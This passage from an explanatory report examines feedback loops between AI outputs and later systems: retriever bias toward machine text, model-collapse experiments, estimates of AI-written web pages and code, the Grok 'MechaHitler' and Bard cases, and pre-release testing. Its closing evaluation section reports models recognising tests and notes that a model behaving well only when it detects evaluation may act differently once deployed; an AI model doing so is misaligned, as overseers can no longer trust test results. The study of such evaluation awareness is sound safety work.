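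Gauthier and colleagues' data suggest a similar levelling off. After seven weeks, 42.5% of the priorities named by people who had switched the algorithm on were Republican ones, compared with 43.3% for people who had already been using it before the experiment, many presumably for much longer than seven weeks, and kept it. Negative views of Zelensky were also almost equally common, at 40.9% and 41.0%. If years of exposure kept pushing opinions to the right, the long-term users should have been further right. The two groups chose different feeds to begin with, so they might have differed without the algorithm, but the figures give no sign of a much larger effect from longer use.

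Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that tracked real YouTube users over many months and found that their consumption of radical videos did not increase on average. It could still have increased among a small group of users. To measure the long-term effect directly, a platform would need to randomly assign new members to different feeds from the day they join, before they follow anyone, and then survey them for several years.

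## Experiments that feed generative models their own output

A platform could give its new members different feeds for years, but nobody can keep machine-written text off the web for half the world. Researchers therefore study the feedback loops of generative models mainly in closed experiments, where they repeatedly feed a model's output back to it. They choose how much human text to keep, how much machine text to add and who selects it, and the results depend heavily on those choices.

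### How a model answers from documents

The input route runs largely through *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Chatbots that search the web work this way. A typical system goes through these steps:

1. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and stores them in a searchable index.
2. A user asks a question, and a *retriever* scores the passages by how relevant they seem.
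3. In some systems, a slower but more accurate model called a re-ranker reorders the best candidates.
4. The system gives the top few passages to the language model along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer based on the passages and on what it learned in training, often with citations.

Only the few passages the retriever ranks highest can affect the answer, so the retriever controls exposure much as a ranker does in a feed. If someone publishes the answer and the index adds the new page, the retriever can select that page for later answers, which completes the feedback loop.

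Keyword retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, score a passage by the words it shares with the query and give rare words more weight. Neural retrievers convert the query and the passage into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so they can match "car" with "automobile".

### Does search favour machine-written text?

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. They used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite every document in two collections, one of 5,183 scientific abstracts and one of 109,739 Wikipedia documents, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. In a blind check of 50 pairs from each collection, people judged the two versions equally relevant for 100% of the abstract pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs.

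A neural retriever called ANCE put the human version of the right Wikipedia document first for 22.2% of queries and the machine version first for 29.1%. All four neural retrievers in the study tended to rank machine versions higher, which Dai and colleagues call *source bias*. The retrievers did about equally well when they searched only human versions or only machine versions, so the machine versions were not simply easier to find. One re-ranker put the machine version of an abstract first about twice as often as the human version. BM25, a keyword method, mostly ranked human text higher, although *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes keyword methods as varying in which kind of text they rank higher.

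A replication did not support the wider claim that neural retrievers are biased by nature. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original result but noted that all four neural retrievers had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. They then tested retrievers at different stages of training. The table shows how often one of them, Contriever, ranked each version of the correct Wikipedia document first.

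| Contriever's relevance training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human-written Wikipedia documents | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Machine rewrites of the same documents | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same retriever can therefore favour either kind of text, depending on its training data. The last two rows may exaggerate this effect, because the training documents came from the collection used in the test, and Contriever may have learned particular texts as well as a style. But the last row shows how the two routes could reinforce each other. If a search company trains its next retriever on a web full of machine-written pages, the retriever may rank such pages higher.

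Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured LLM-generated text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairs, though the preference was not always statistically significant. Three retrievers without such training favoured it in 16 of 42 pairs, and in 38 of 42 after they were trained on MS MARCO.

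Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Many suspected *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to word i of n. If every word has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to produce likely words.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite documents with varying randomness in its word choice. The more predictable the rewrites were on average (that is, the lower their perplexity), the higher the retriever ANCE scored them. They then tried to isolate the effect of perplexity statistically and found a significant negative effect on scores in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. Their method assumes that machine rewriting affects a document's score only through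 perplexity. If rewriting also makes a passage more focused, the method wrongly counts that as an effect of perplexity.

Xion and Nejdl compared the documents pair by pair. If low perplexity caused the bias, a retriever should usually give the higher score to the version with lower perplexity for that retriever. The retrievers did so only about half the time, and Contriever did so for 42.2% of the scientific abstracts. Huang and colleagues found a correlation between perplexity and scores across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, but it was never stronger than −0.033.

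Huang and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation. The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words, and machine text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to rank passages higher for a style that often accompanies relevance. Correcting for these differences, either when choosing training examples or in the trained retriever, reduced the bias.

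Other parts of a search system may not share this bias. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that graded documents for relevance gave machine rewrites no higher grades than the originals. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can favour human authors when told who wrote each source. However, *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark based on over 1,000 experiments, found that neural retrievers with better ranking performance tended to have more source bias. A company that chooses its retriever by accuracy alone may therefore end up with a more biased one.

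Most of these tests paired every human document with a machine-written counterpart on the same subject. This isolates a preference well but doesn't represent the web well, because machine-written pages there often cover different subjects from human ones. The tests also left out signals such as links and a site's reputation, which commercial search engines can use.

### Answers that return to the index

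Even a mild preference could build up if answers are repeatedly added to the documents being searched. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with 200 factual questions from each of four collections. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) gradually added machine-written articles to the search results for 1,000 queries. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) used 1,019 questions that have no single right answer, such as who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch. The table describes the most realistic of its three designs, in which new articles compete with the original pages in a search.

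| Experiment | Starting documents | Added for each question per round | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A large human-written collection | Answers from five language models | 10 | Human text falls below 10% of the top 50 results |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten web pages per query | One article based on the original pages | 20 | About 80% of the top ten results are machine-written |
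| Druck and Smith | Web pages that AI search tools had cited | One article based on the model's latest answer | Up to 30 | For 74 to 83% of questions, the model gives essentially one answer |

Machine-written text took over in the first two experiments partly because so much of it was added. By the last round of Yu and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the 30 documents for each query were machine-written, so a random top ten would have been 67% machine-written on average. The actual share was 81% with BM25 as the ranker and 80% with a language model. The machine-written documents also had some legitimate advantages. They contained the right answer more often than the original pages did (67% against 52%), and the researchers had told the model to write like a specialist in search optimization.

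In Chen and colleagues' experiment, five new answers per question each round would total 50 after ten rounds, enough to fill the whole top 50. Few questions on the real web have 50 pages written specifically to answer them.

Answer accuracy hardly changed in either experiment. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, it went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language-model ranker. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, the search results behind the answers changed a great deal. The first machine-written documents often improved these results. On one set of trivia questions, the share with a correct answer in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. Over the following rounds, this share fell for most retrievers, by an average of about 20% in the two question sets with reported figures.

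Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, while the top five search results contain the right answer to 80. As the model's answers fill the index, the top results come to repeat them, whether right or wrong. The model still scores 60%, but a careful reader who checks the sources can no longer catch its mistakes on 20 of the questions, because the top results have lost the right answer. Chen and colleagues found this kind of polarization by the tenth round, when very few questions were still switching between right and wrong answers, and a developer who measured only answer accuracy would have missed it.

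Yu and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem, because every new article drew on the original web pages and never on earlier answers. They separately tested articles with deliberately false details. When BM25 ranked the results, these articles made up 19% of the top ten in the last round, and answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The language-model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten.

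Druck and Smith measured variety instead of accuracy. They had a model answer each question ten times per round. They counted a request for a list as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same people, products or places, and a request for advice as collapsed when all the pairs of answers they checked were paraphrases of each other. Across all three designs, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. Almost a third of the questions in one set met the definition before the loop began, but they saw no collapse in control runs without feedback.

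Chance strongly influenced which answers survived. The streamer xQc appeared in half of the first answers about Twitch and in every answer by the fifth round, while Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, disappeared. Nine runs of the same question ended with different lists, much as the same songs did well in some worlds of the artificial music market and badly in others. Even among names that appeared in all ten of the first answers, about 7 to 10% had dropped out by the end.

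The collapse was probably fast because models relied heavily on articles based on their own answers. In the second round of one design, the model cited 38.9% of these articles, compared with 9.4% of other machine-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. Adjusting for eight ratings of quality still left a gap of about 26 percentage points. Machine authorship in general mattered little in this experiment, since the model cited other machine-written pages only slightly more often than human-written ones. It may have cited the articles based on its own answers more often because they matched its style, or because they answered the question the way it would have. Druck and Smith did not test whether one model favours another's articles, so a web written by many different models might collapse more slowly.

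The most extreme design exaggerates the danger by replacing every original page after the first round. The search design keeps the originals but adds no new human pages, so a pool that started with ten pages would be about three quarters model-written by round 30. The early results are harder to dismiss. In a design that replaced one page per round, the share of list questions that had collapsed rose from 3% to 23% after a single replacement. One company could publish such a page about its own products, although a real search engine might never retrieve it. The experiment does not show that commercial chatbots have collapsed, since they may already filter out pages that resemble each other.

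### Training on a model's own output

The best-known result about the training route is *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when language models train repeatedly on their own output, their text becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original data.

Druck and Smith use a die to explain one reason models lose information when they are trained on generated output. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then builds a new die that matches those ten rolls. The new die can never land on 2. The chance of missing any particular number in ten rolls is about 16%, and the chance of missing at least one of the six is about 73%. Language models lose rare words and facts in the same way, because each model learns from a limited sample of the last one's output.

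Larger samples slow the loss but don't prevent it. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of texts, and each new model trains only on 1,000 texts from the previous one and copies their frequencies exactly. The phrase has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of vanishing in the first round, but about an 80% chance of vanishing within 100 rounds, because its share drifts up and down at random and can't recover once it reaches zero. Real models can lose rare material faster, because developers often make them favour likely words when generating text.

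This example replaces all the old data in every round, which developers have little reason to do. If they instead keep the original 1,000 texts and add 1,000 machine-written ones each round, a phrase in the original data never disappears. Each round also changes the total less than the last, because the new texts are a smaller share of it. The new texts in round t add 1/t² as much variance as the first sample did, so the total variance never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first sample. The phrase's share would typically stay within about 0.4 percentage points of 1%, however many rounds followed. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proves a limit of this kind for linear regression, a simple statistical model.

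Keeping old data helps an accurate model stay accurate, but it also preserves early mistakes, which is why Hardt's theory predicts slower correction when old machine-made text accumulates. A model's command of common language seems unlikely to collapse completely if its developer keeps its human data and continues to collect more. The risk is greater for subjects that have few human texts and where most new documents come from models.

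### When people choose what returns

When people ask a model for several versions and publish the one they like, the next model learns from their choices. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which users repeatedly pick one of several outputs while their tastes gradually shift towards what the model produces. If pₜ(x) is the share of output x in round t, then

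pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) H(x)

where η is the proportion of training data that users selected from the model's output, p_ref is a fixed reference collection, such as human-made texts, and H is above 1 for outputs that users select more often than average.

Suppose a model writes product descriptions in two styles, A and B, equally often. Users see two random descriptions and keep one. When the styles differ, they choose A 60% of the time. If each new model trains only on the descriptions users kept from the previous one, A's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, about 60% after two, 89% after ten and 99% after 20. By then the model rarely writes in style B, although users would still choose it 40% of the time when shown both styles.

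If a fifth of each training set instead comes from a fixed collection with equal numbers of A and B, A's share settles at about 68% from any starting mix. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data also leads to a single stable mix when users' tastes change with exposure. The bound in their proof guarantees such a mix only if reference data make up more than five sixths of the training set, but the example suggests that much less can be enough.

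In Wei and colleagues' theoretical model, an output with an early lead can take over completely when there is no reference data, as users come to prefer whatever they see most. Their theorem covers only an output that already makes up more than three quarters of what the generative model produces. They tested their theory on image generators and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

Adding selection by users makes the experiments on model collapse more realistic, but training only on what users select is unrealistic. Selection can also be useful. If A were working code and B were code with a bug, a developer would want B to disappear. Wei and colleagues' model measures quality only by what users prefer, so it can't be used to distinguish improvement from a mere loss of variety. Recommender engineers have the same difficulty when they use popularity as a measure of quality.

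### Language models inside recommenders

Companies can also put a language model inside a recommender to write user profiles, fill gaps in the data or choose which items to show. The model's mistakes can then become part of the log. Suppose it wrongly infers that a user likes golf. The recommender shows the user golf videos, the user clicks on one out of curiosity, and the next version trains on a record that seems to confirm the mistake.

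In simulated loops on standard recommendation datasets, language models in these roles amplified popularity bias and added false signals, and exposure gradually became more polarized. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* also cites work in which source bias grew as recommenders learned from machine-written content. These simulations retrain the recommender repeatedly, much as real platforms do, but their users are artificial. Real users might ignore the golf videos, and the recommender could then correct its mistake. A platform could check whether this happens with a live test that keeps the two arms' logs separate.

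## Machine-written documents and code in the deployed world

In the experiments on collapse, researchers chose how much machine-written text to add, and some added enough to fill every search result. The danger to real systems depends on how much of this text people publish and how often models read it. Researchers have rough estimates of how much is published but know far less about what models read. They can trace a model's output through a document to a later answer in only a few cases.

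### The web

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how many pages in all languages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined only English pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers newly published English articles.

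| Study | Sample | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to August 2026 | 24% of all pages, 33% of English-only pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 pages, 2021 to July 2026 | 10% of all English pages, over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release |
| Graphite | 55,400 articles, 2020 to March 2026 | 50% of articles published in early 2026 |

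The Pew figure and the 33% are hard to reconcile, because they describe English pages from the same archive only a month apart, and both rely on a detector called Open Pangram. Part of the gap comes from correcting for the detector's errors, which Pew did not do. If a detector flags a share q of pages, wrongly flags a share f of human pages and catches a share s of machine-written ones, the true share is

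(q − f) / (s − f)

Pew's detector flagged 10% of pages, compared with about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text in a large benchmark. Adjusting for these rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, still far below Visokay and colleagues' 33%. Counting pages that mix English with another language would lower their figure only to about 28%.

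The remaining gap probably exists because the teams used different criteria for which pages to count. Visokay and colleagues include AI-edited pages, and their version of the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests a more lenient cutoff than Pew's. They could easily count a page that someone wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish, while Pew might not. The studies agree that the share is rising and is much higher on .com sites than on government and university sites, but its level is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

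Some of the corrections are also very large. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, though people presumably wrote almost all of those pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20% of such mixed-language pages are now machine-written, so more than half of the detector's flags there would be false alarms. In other languages, it caught only 36% of machine-written text. To address these problems, the team estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page and added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with English text. They also ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages, and it flagged only two, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags on those pages as mistakes.

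Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors. Each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and on average each missed fewer than 2% of the articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. But Graphite did not test articles that a model drafted and a person then rewrote, which are probably harder to classify.

### New pages and old ones

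Graphite's figure for the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, but Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the share of all pages sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in the two years before January 2025 to 8.1 since then. If the share of new articles is constant, growth in the total share would normally slow. Suppose a tenth of all pages are replaced each year and half of the new ones are machine-written. Starting from zero, the total share rises by 5 points in the first year, 4.5 in the second and about 4 in the third, and it never passes 50%.

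Both results can be right, because most web pages aren't articles. A shop can generate thousands of product descriptions without publishing anything that Graphite would count. Site owners can also have a model rewrite old pages, and can replace pages more often as writing becomes cheaper. A developer therefore can't safely assume from Graphite's plateau that the web has stopped changing.

### Published pages and search results

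A search engine shows only a few pages, so the share of machine-written text that people and models see could be very different from the share on the web. Graphite says it found in a separate study that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. It suspects that publishers noticed this, which would explain the plateau. Graphite sells search advice to companies, so it has both expertise and a commercial interest in the subject.

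Visokay and colleagues provide indirect support. They grouped sites by PageRank, which measures how central a site is, based on how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are. PageRank can also represent how much time someone following links at random would spend on a site. The most central sites include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the least central include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. In August 2026, machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central. Over the whole period, the most central group held only about 4% of pages but would have received 30% of the random visitor's time.

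Readers who mostly use well-known sites therefore probably see pages with less machine-written text than average. But someone who asks about a local roofer or an obscure product may get results mainly from the periphery, where the share of machine-written text is highest. Links are also only one of the signals that search engines use. None of these studies measured the share of machine-written text in what chatbots retrieve, which is needed to judge how closely the collapse experiments resemble real searches.

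### Research papers

Detectors for research writing also need a threshold for what counts as AI-generated. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) applied a commercial detector, Originality.AI, to articles published in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025, and reports an increase in detected AI-generated text. It counted an article if the detector gave at least a 50% chance that more than a tenth of the text was AI-generated, so an article could count even if its authors wrote most of it themselves.

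Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues used word frequencies instead of detectors to estimate language-model use in a 2025 paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Using over 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they predicted how often each word would appear in 2024 from its use in earlier years, then compared that with how often it did appear. If a word should appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 3%, something new has affected at least 2% of them. Combining many such words, they estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. This is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. However, the method cannot distinguish an abstract that a model edited from one whose author has adopted the model's vocabulary.

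### Public code

Machine-written code is harder to detect than machine-written prose because good human code is also repetitive and predictable. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several detectors on eight well-known projects. In one project, Go-github, the share of code flagged as likely machine-written was 82% in 2021, before coding assistants were in wide use, and fell to 70% by 2025. Most of the flags must have been false alarms, and a study that began in 2025 might have mistaken them for evidence of heavy AI use.

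A detector built for one kind of code may do better. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained one on 4,000 human-written Python functions, including many from 2018, and on versions of them written by language models. The paper estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American contributors added to GitHub, the largest host of public code, at the end of 2024. That estimate predates most of today's coding agents, which can carry out whole programming tasks.

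Other researchers count the traces that AI tools leave, such as a bot's account name. This method produces few false positives but misses many cases. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched 180 million repositories with several methods and found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching only for bot accounts, as most such studies do, would have found 3.3% of them. By April 2026, the agents it could identify were making over 320,000 commits a month. Counting pull requests instead of commits also changes which agent appears to lead. OpenAI's Codex was the largest by pull requests but almost absent from commits, while the reverse was true of Claude Code.

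*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs that AI had written code. This figure is a minimum, and it comes from an unusual group of programmers, so it is not an estimate for public code in general.

The same study found that reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines of code than before, both on pull requests with signs of AI use and on those without. AI use that left no signs may explain some of the decline in the second group. Reviewers may also have had more to read, since the typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code as in early 2024. In the theoretical work on self-training, human selection helped determine which outputs survived, and less thorough review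 of public code would weaken that selection.

### A joke about Bard

In March 2023, a clear early case of one chatbot repeating another's mistake unfolded in about a day. A commenter on Hacker News joked that Google would close its new chatbot, Bard, within a year. When a user asked Bard about this, it answered that it had already shut down, and the user posted the exchange on Twitter. News sites reported the error, and Microsoft's Bing Chat then found the reports and stated that Bard had shut down on March 21. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023) quotes *The Verge*'s account, in which Bing cited one of the news articles as evidence. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) adds that its own article was among those Bing had found.

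Every step in this case can be traced, and the false date makes it very unlikely that Bing got the claim from its training data. The articles had described Bard's answer as a mistake, so accurate reporting did not prevent the error from spreading. But the error came from another company's model rather than Bing's own, and a single wrong answer doesn't show that it spread any further.

### Grok's surname

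Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has encountered reports of its own behaviour. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update containing old code, which had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The input that caused the problem came from X users, not from Grok's earlier answers.

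The feedback loop came after the posts, which became a meme and were covered by outlets such as The Intercept (2025). A week later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one. The searches then "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'"

The statement confirms that Grok's output led to documents that influenced its later answers, and this feedback loop did not require retraining the model. xAI was in a good position to know because it could see Grok's searches, and it had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation. It did not identify the pages Grok had read, so outsiders can't tell whether joking posts or serious news reports were responsible.

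xAI responded by changing Grok's instructions. The new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. This should break the loop, but it also blocks accurate reports. The Intercept had written a few days earlier that Grok was denying the antisemitic episode had ever happened. A user who asks about it needs a model that can look it up.

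### An encyclopedia that edits itself

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025. It provides the largest documented supply of one model's text to other models. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations of it in AI answers, against 24.9 million for Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited it most. Law works for Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, and the counts come from its own database of prompts, so they are better for comparing the two sites than for estimating how often users see either one.

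The number may also have peaked early. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* quotes an analyst who found that ChatGPT and two Google AI services started recommending Grokipedia less often in late January or early February 2026, just as it lost visibility in ordinary Google results. If search rankings caused the drop, a change by one search company can alter what several chatbots read.

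A citation shows that a chatbot found a page, and perhaps used it, but not that the page changed the answer. This matters for Grokipedia because *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of it is highly derivative of Wikipedia. A chatbot that takes a date of birth from Grokipedia would often have given the same date without it. The two encyclopedias differ more on elected officials and controversial topics, and Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, so an effect is more likely on those subjects. To detect one, researchers would need to find a claim that appeared only in Grokipedia before a chatbot repeated it.

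Grok also edited its own earlier text in Grokipedia. People could suggest changes for Grok to accept or reject, but Grok increasingly made suggestions too. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that Grok came to make more than three quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two thirds of its own and 70% of those from people, so it showed no sign of favouring itself. These rates do not measure whether its edits made the articles more accurate.

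That loop has since stopped. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions in the three months before August. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the article text. The page on SpaceX did not mention that the company had gone public in June. Any chatbot that relies on such pages now has a different problem, because their text no longer changes and is going out of date.

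### The languages and libraries that models choose

When a coding model starts a project, other programmers and assistants must work with what it wrote. Its choice of language or library (a package of ready-made code) is especially hard to reverse.

In a 2025 paper, *LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models programming tasks that did not specify a language. The models used Python for 90 to 97% of standard benchmark problems. Python suits short exercises, so this may be harmless, but the models also chose it in 58% of cases when asked to start projects for which it was a poor fit, such as those that need high speed. They often recommended one language when asked and then wrote in another. They also favoured well-established libraries over newer alternatives.

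This resembles popularity bias in recommenders, except that an established library often deserves its popularity, because it has had more testing and more people can maintain code that uses it. The researchers picked project tasks where the usual choice was a poor one, so those tasks are better evidence of a bias than the library choices.

The study shows which languages and libraries models choose when the prompt doesn't specify them. A programmer working on an existing project has usually already chosen the language, and can name a library in the request. Showing that real use has become more concentrated would require adoption data. Even a clear rise in Python's share would be ambiguous, because Python was growing before coding assistants arrived and is the main language of AI research. The eight models are also old, and an agent that can search current documentation may choose differently.

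### Questions that people no longer ask in public

New libraries are at a further disadvantage if programmers stop discussing them in public. For years, programmers posted their problems on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose pages became training data for coding models. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measured how use of the site changed after ChatGPT's release. Within six months, activity had fallen by about 25% relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was little help.

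The comparison matters because Stack Overflow's activity was already declining, many beginners found the site unwelcoming, and the most common questions had already been answered. Those problems alone would not explain why the decline suddenly steepened relative to the other sites. The evidence for ChatGPT's role is therefore fairly strong for those first six months. It is weaker for the years since, because rival chatbots spread and the comparison sites were affected too.

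The researchers found that posts of all quality levels declined, so the missing questions were not just duplicates, whose loss would matter little. People now ask many of these questions in private chats, where the company that runs the chatbot can learn from them but the public cannot. The drop in posting is a supply-side response like the ones on video platforms, where creators who received less exposure made fewer videos. Here people contribute less because a model meets the need that used to bring them to the site.

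### Words that people pick up from models

Pew's web sample also shows a change in style. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026, and em dashes roughly doubled. Machine-written pages could account for all of this, so it does not show that people write differently. If about a third of the newer pages are machine-written and human writers still use the words at the old rate, the machine-written pages would need to use them about four and a half times as often as human writers do, which is plausible. The words have hardly become more frequent since early 2024, even though the share of machine-written pages kept growing, so newer models may use them less.

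Speech is better evidence than writing of chatbots' influence on people's own language, since fewer people speak from a chatbot's draft. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, first released in 2024, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. Soon after ChatGPT's release, words it favours, including "delve" and "meticulous", became more common than earlier trends and similar words would predict. Some speakers may have read from scripts that a model had edited, but that explanation is less convincing for conversational podcasts.

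People have always picked up expressions from what they read, and a few fashionable words do little harm. The finding matters more for the theory of retraining, in which fresh human text pulls a model back towards a signal that the model does not affect. If people learn words from models, and perhaps arguments or habits of reasoning too, then even text written without AI is not fully independent of earlier models. So far the evidence covers only vocabulary, and the size of any deeper effect is unknown.

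## How tests of generative models repeat or avoid these errors

When developers decide whether to release a model, its text, code and vocabulary have not yet had time to spread. Their tests resemble those for recommenders, and each test holds fixed something that the release could change.

| Test of a generative model | Recommender counterpart | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with set questions | Predicting hidden clicks | What people ask, and often the documents and tools available |
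| Replay of old conversations | Evaluation on logged data | Who asks, and everything said before the last reply |
| Trial with a small share of users | A/B test | What everyone else writes, and habits that form slowly |
| Conversation with simulated users | Simulation | The rule for how people respond |

### Benchmarks built around old models

A fixed benchmark is better evidence of a model's ability than hidden clicks are of a user's taste. If a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, an unexpected but correct solution still counts, whereas a good recommendation the user never saw lowers the score on the hidden-click test. Benchmarks are much weaker evidence of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

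One reason is how developers choose the questions. OpenAI builds some of its safety benchmarks from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so the old models affect what is in the test, much as an old ranker affects what is in a log. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of prompts, and its developer collects 100 that it failed. If the same model answers them again, it will fail about one, and will seem to have improved although it hasn't changed. Real failures are less random than this, but the selection still favours newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this for one set of attack prompts, saying that earlier models were expected to score worse because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

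Generative models can also recognize a test, a problem that doesn't arise when scoring a ranker on old clicks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of traditional test, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

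A model that recognizes a test when asked may not act on that recognition. But in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's reasoning mentioned such an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently after release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check on another model, Beam, which mentioned being evaluated about as often in safety tests as in normal use, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

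### One conversation, replayed

Replay avoids most of these clues by using real conversations. Suppose Maria tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her job and open a bakery. The old model calls the plan excellent, and she asks for help with a resignation letter. In a replay, a program gives the new model the conversation up to that request and has it write an answer in place of the old model's. Another language model, the grader, then checks the answer for problems, such as encouraging a reckless decision.

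This is an advantage over a log of clicks, because a grader can judge an answer that no user received. However, the new model has to continue from praise it might not have given. If it had started by asking about Maria's savings, she might never have asked for the letter. The log also can't contain her response to the new answer, so the developer doesn't learn whether she resigns, argues or asks for a second opinion.

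These gaps can make a forecast wrong even if the grader makes no mistakes. Imagine that 1,000 people describe similar plans, and 200 of them ask for a resignation letter after the old model praises the plan. If the new model handles 5% of these requests badly, the replay predicts 10 bad answers. But if the new model is cautious from the start, perhaps only 40 people will ask for the letter, resulting in two bad answers. If it flatters people even more than the old one, 500 might ask, resulting in 25. Inverse-propensity scoring has the same limitation, since it changes what the system shows but keeps the old contexts.

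### What replay predicted

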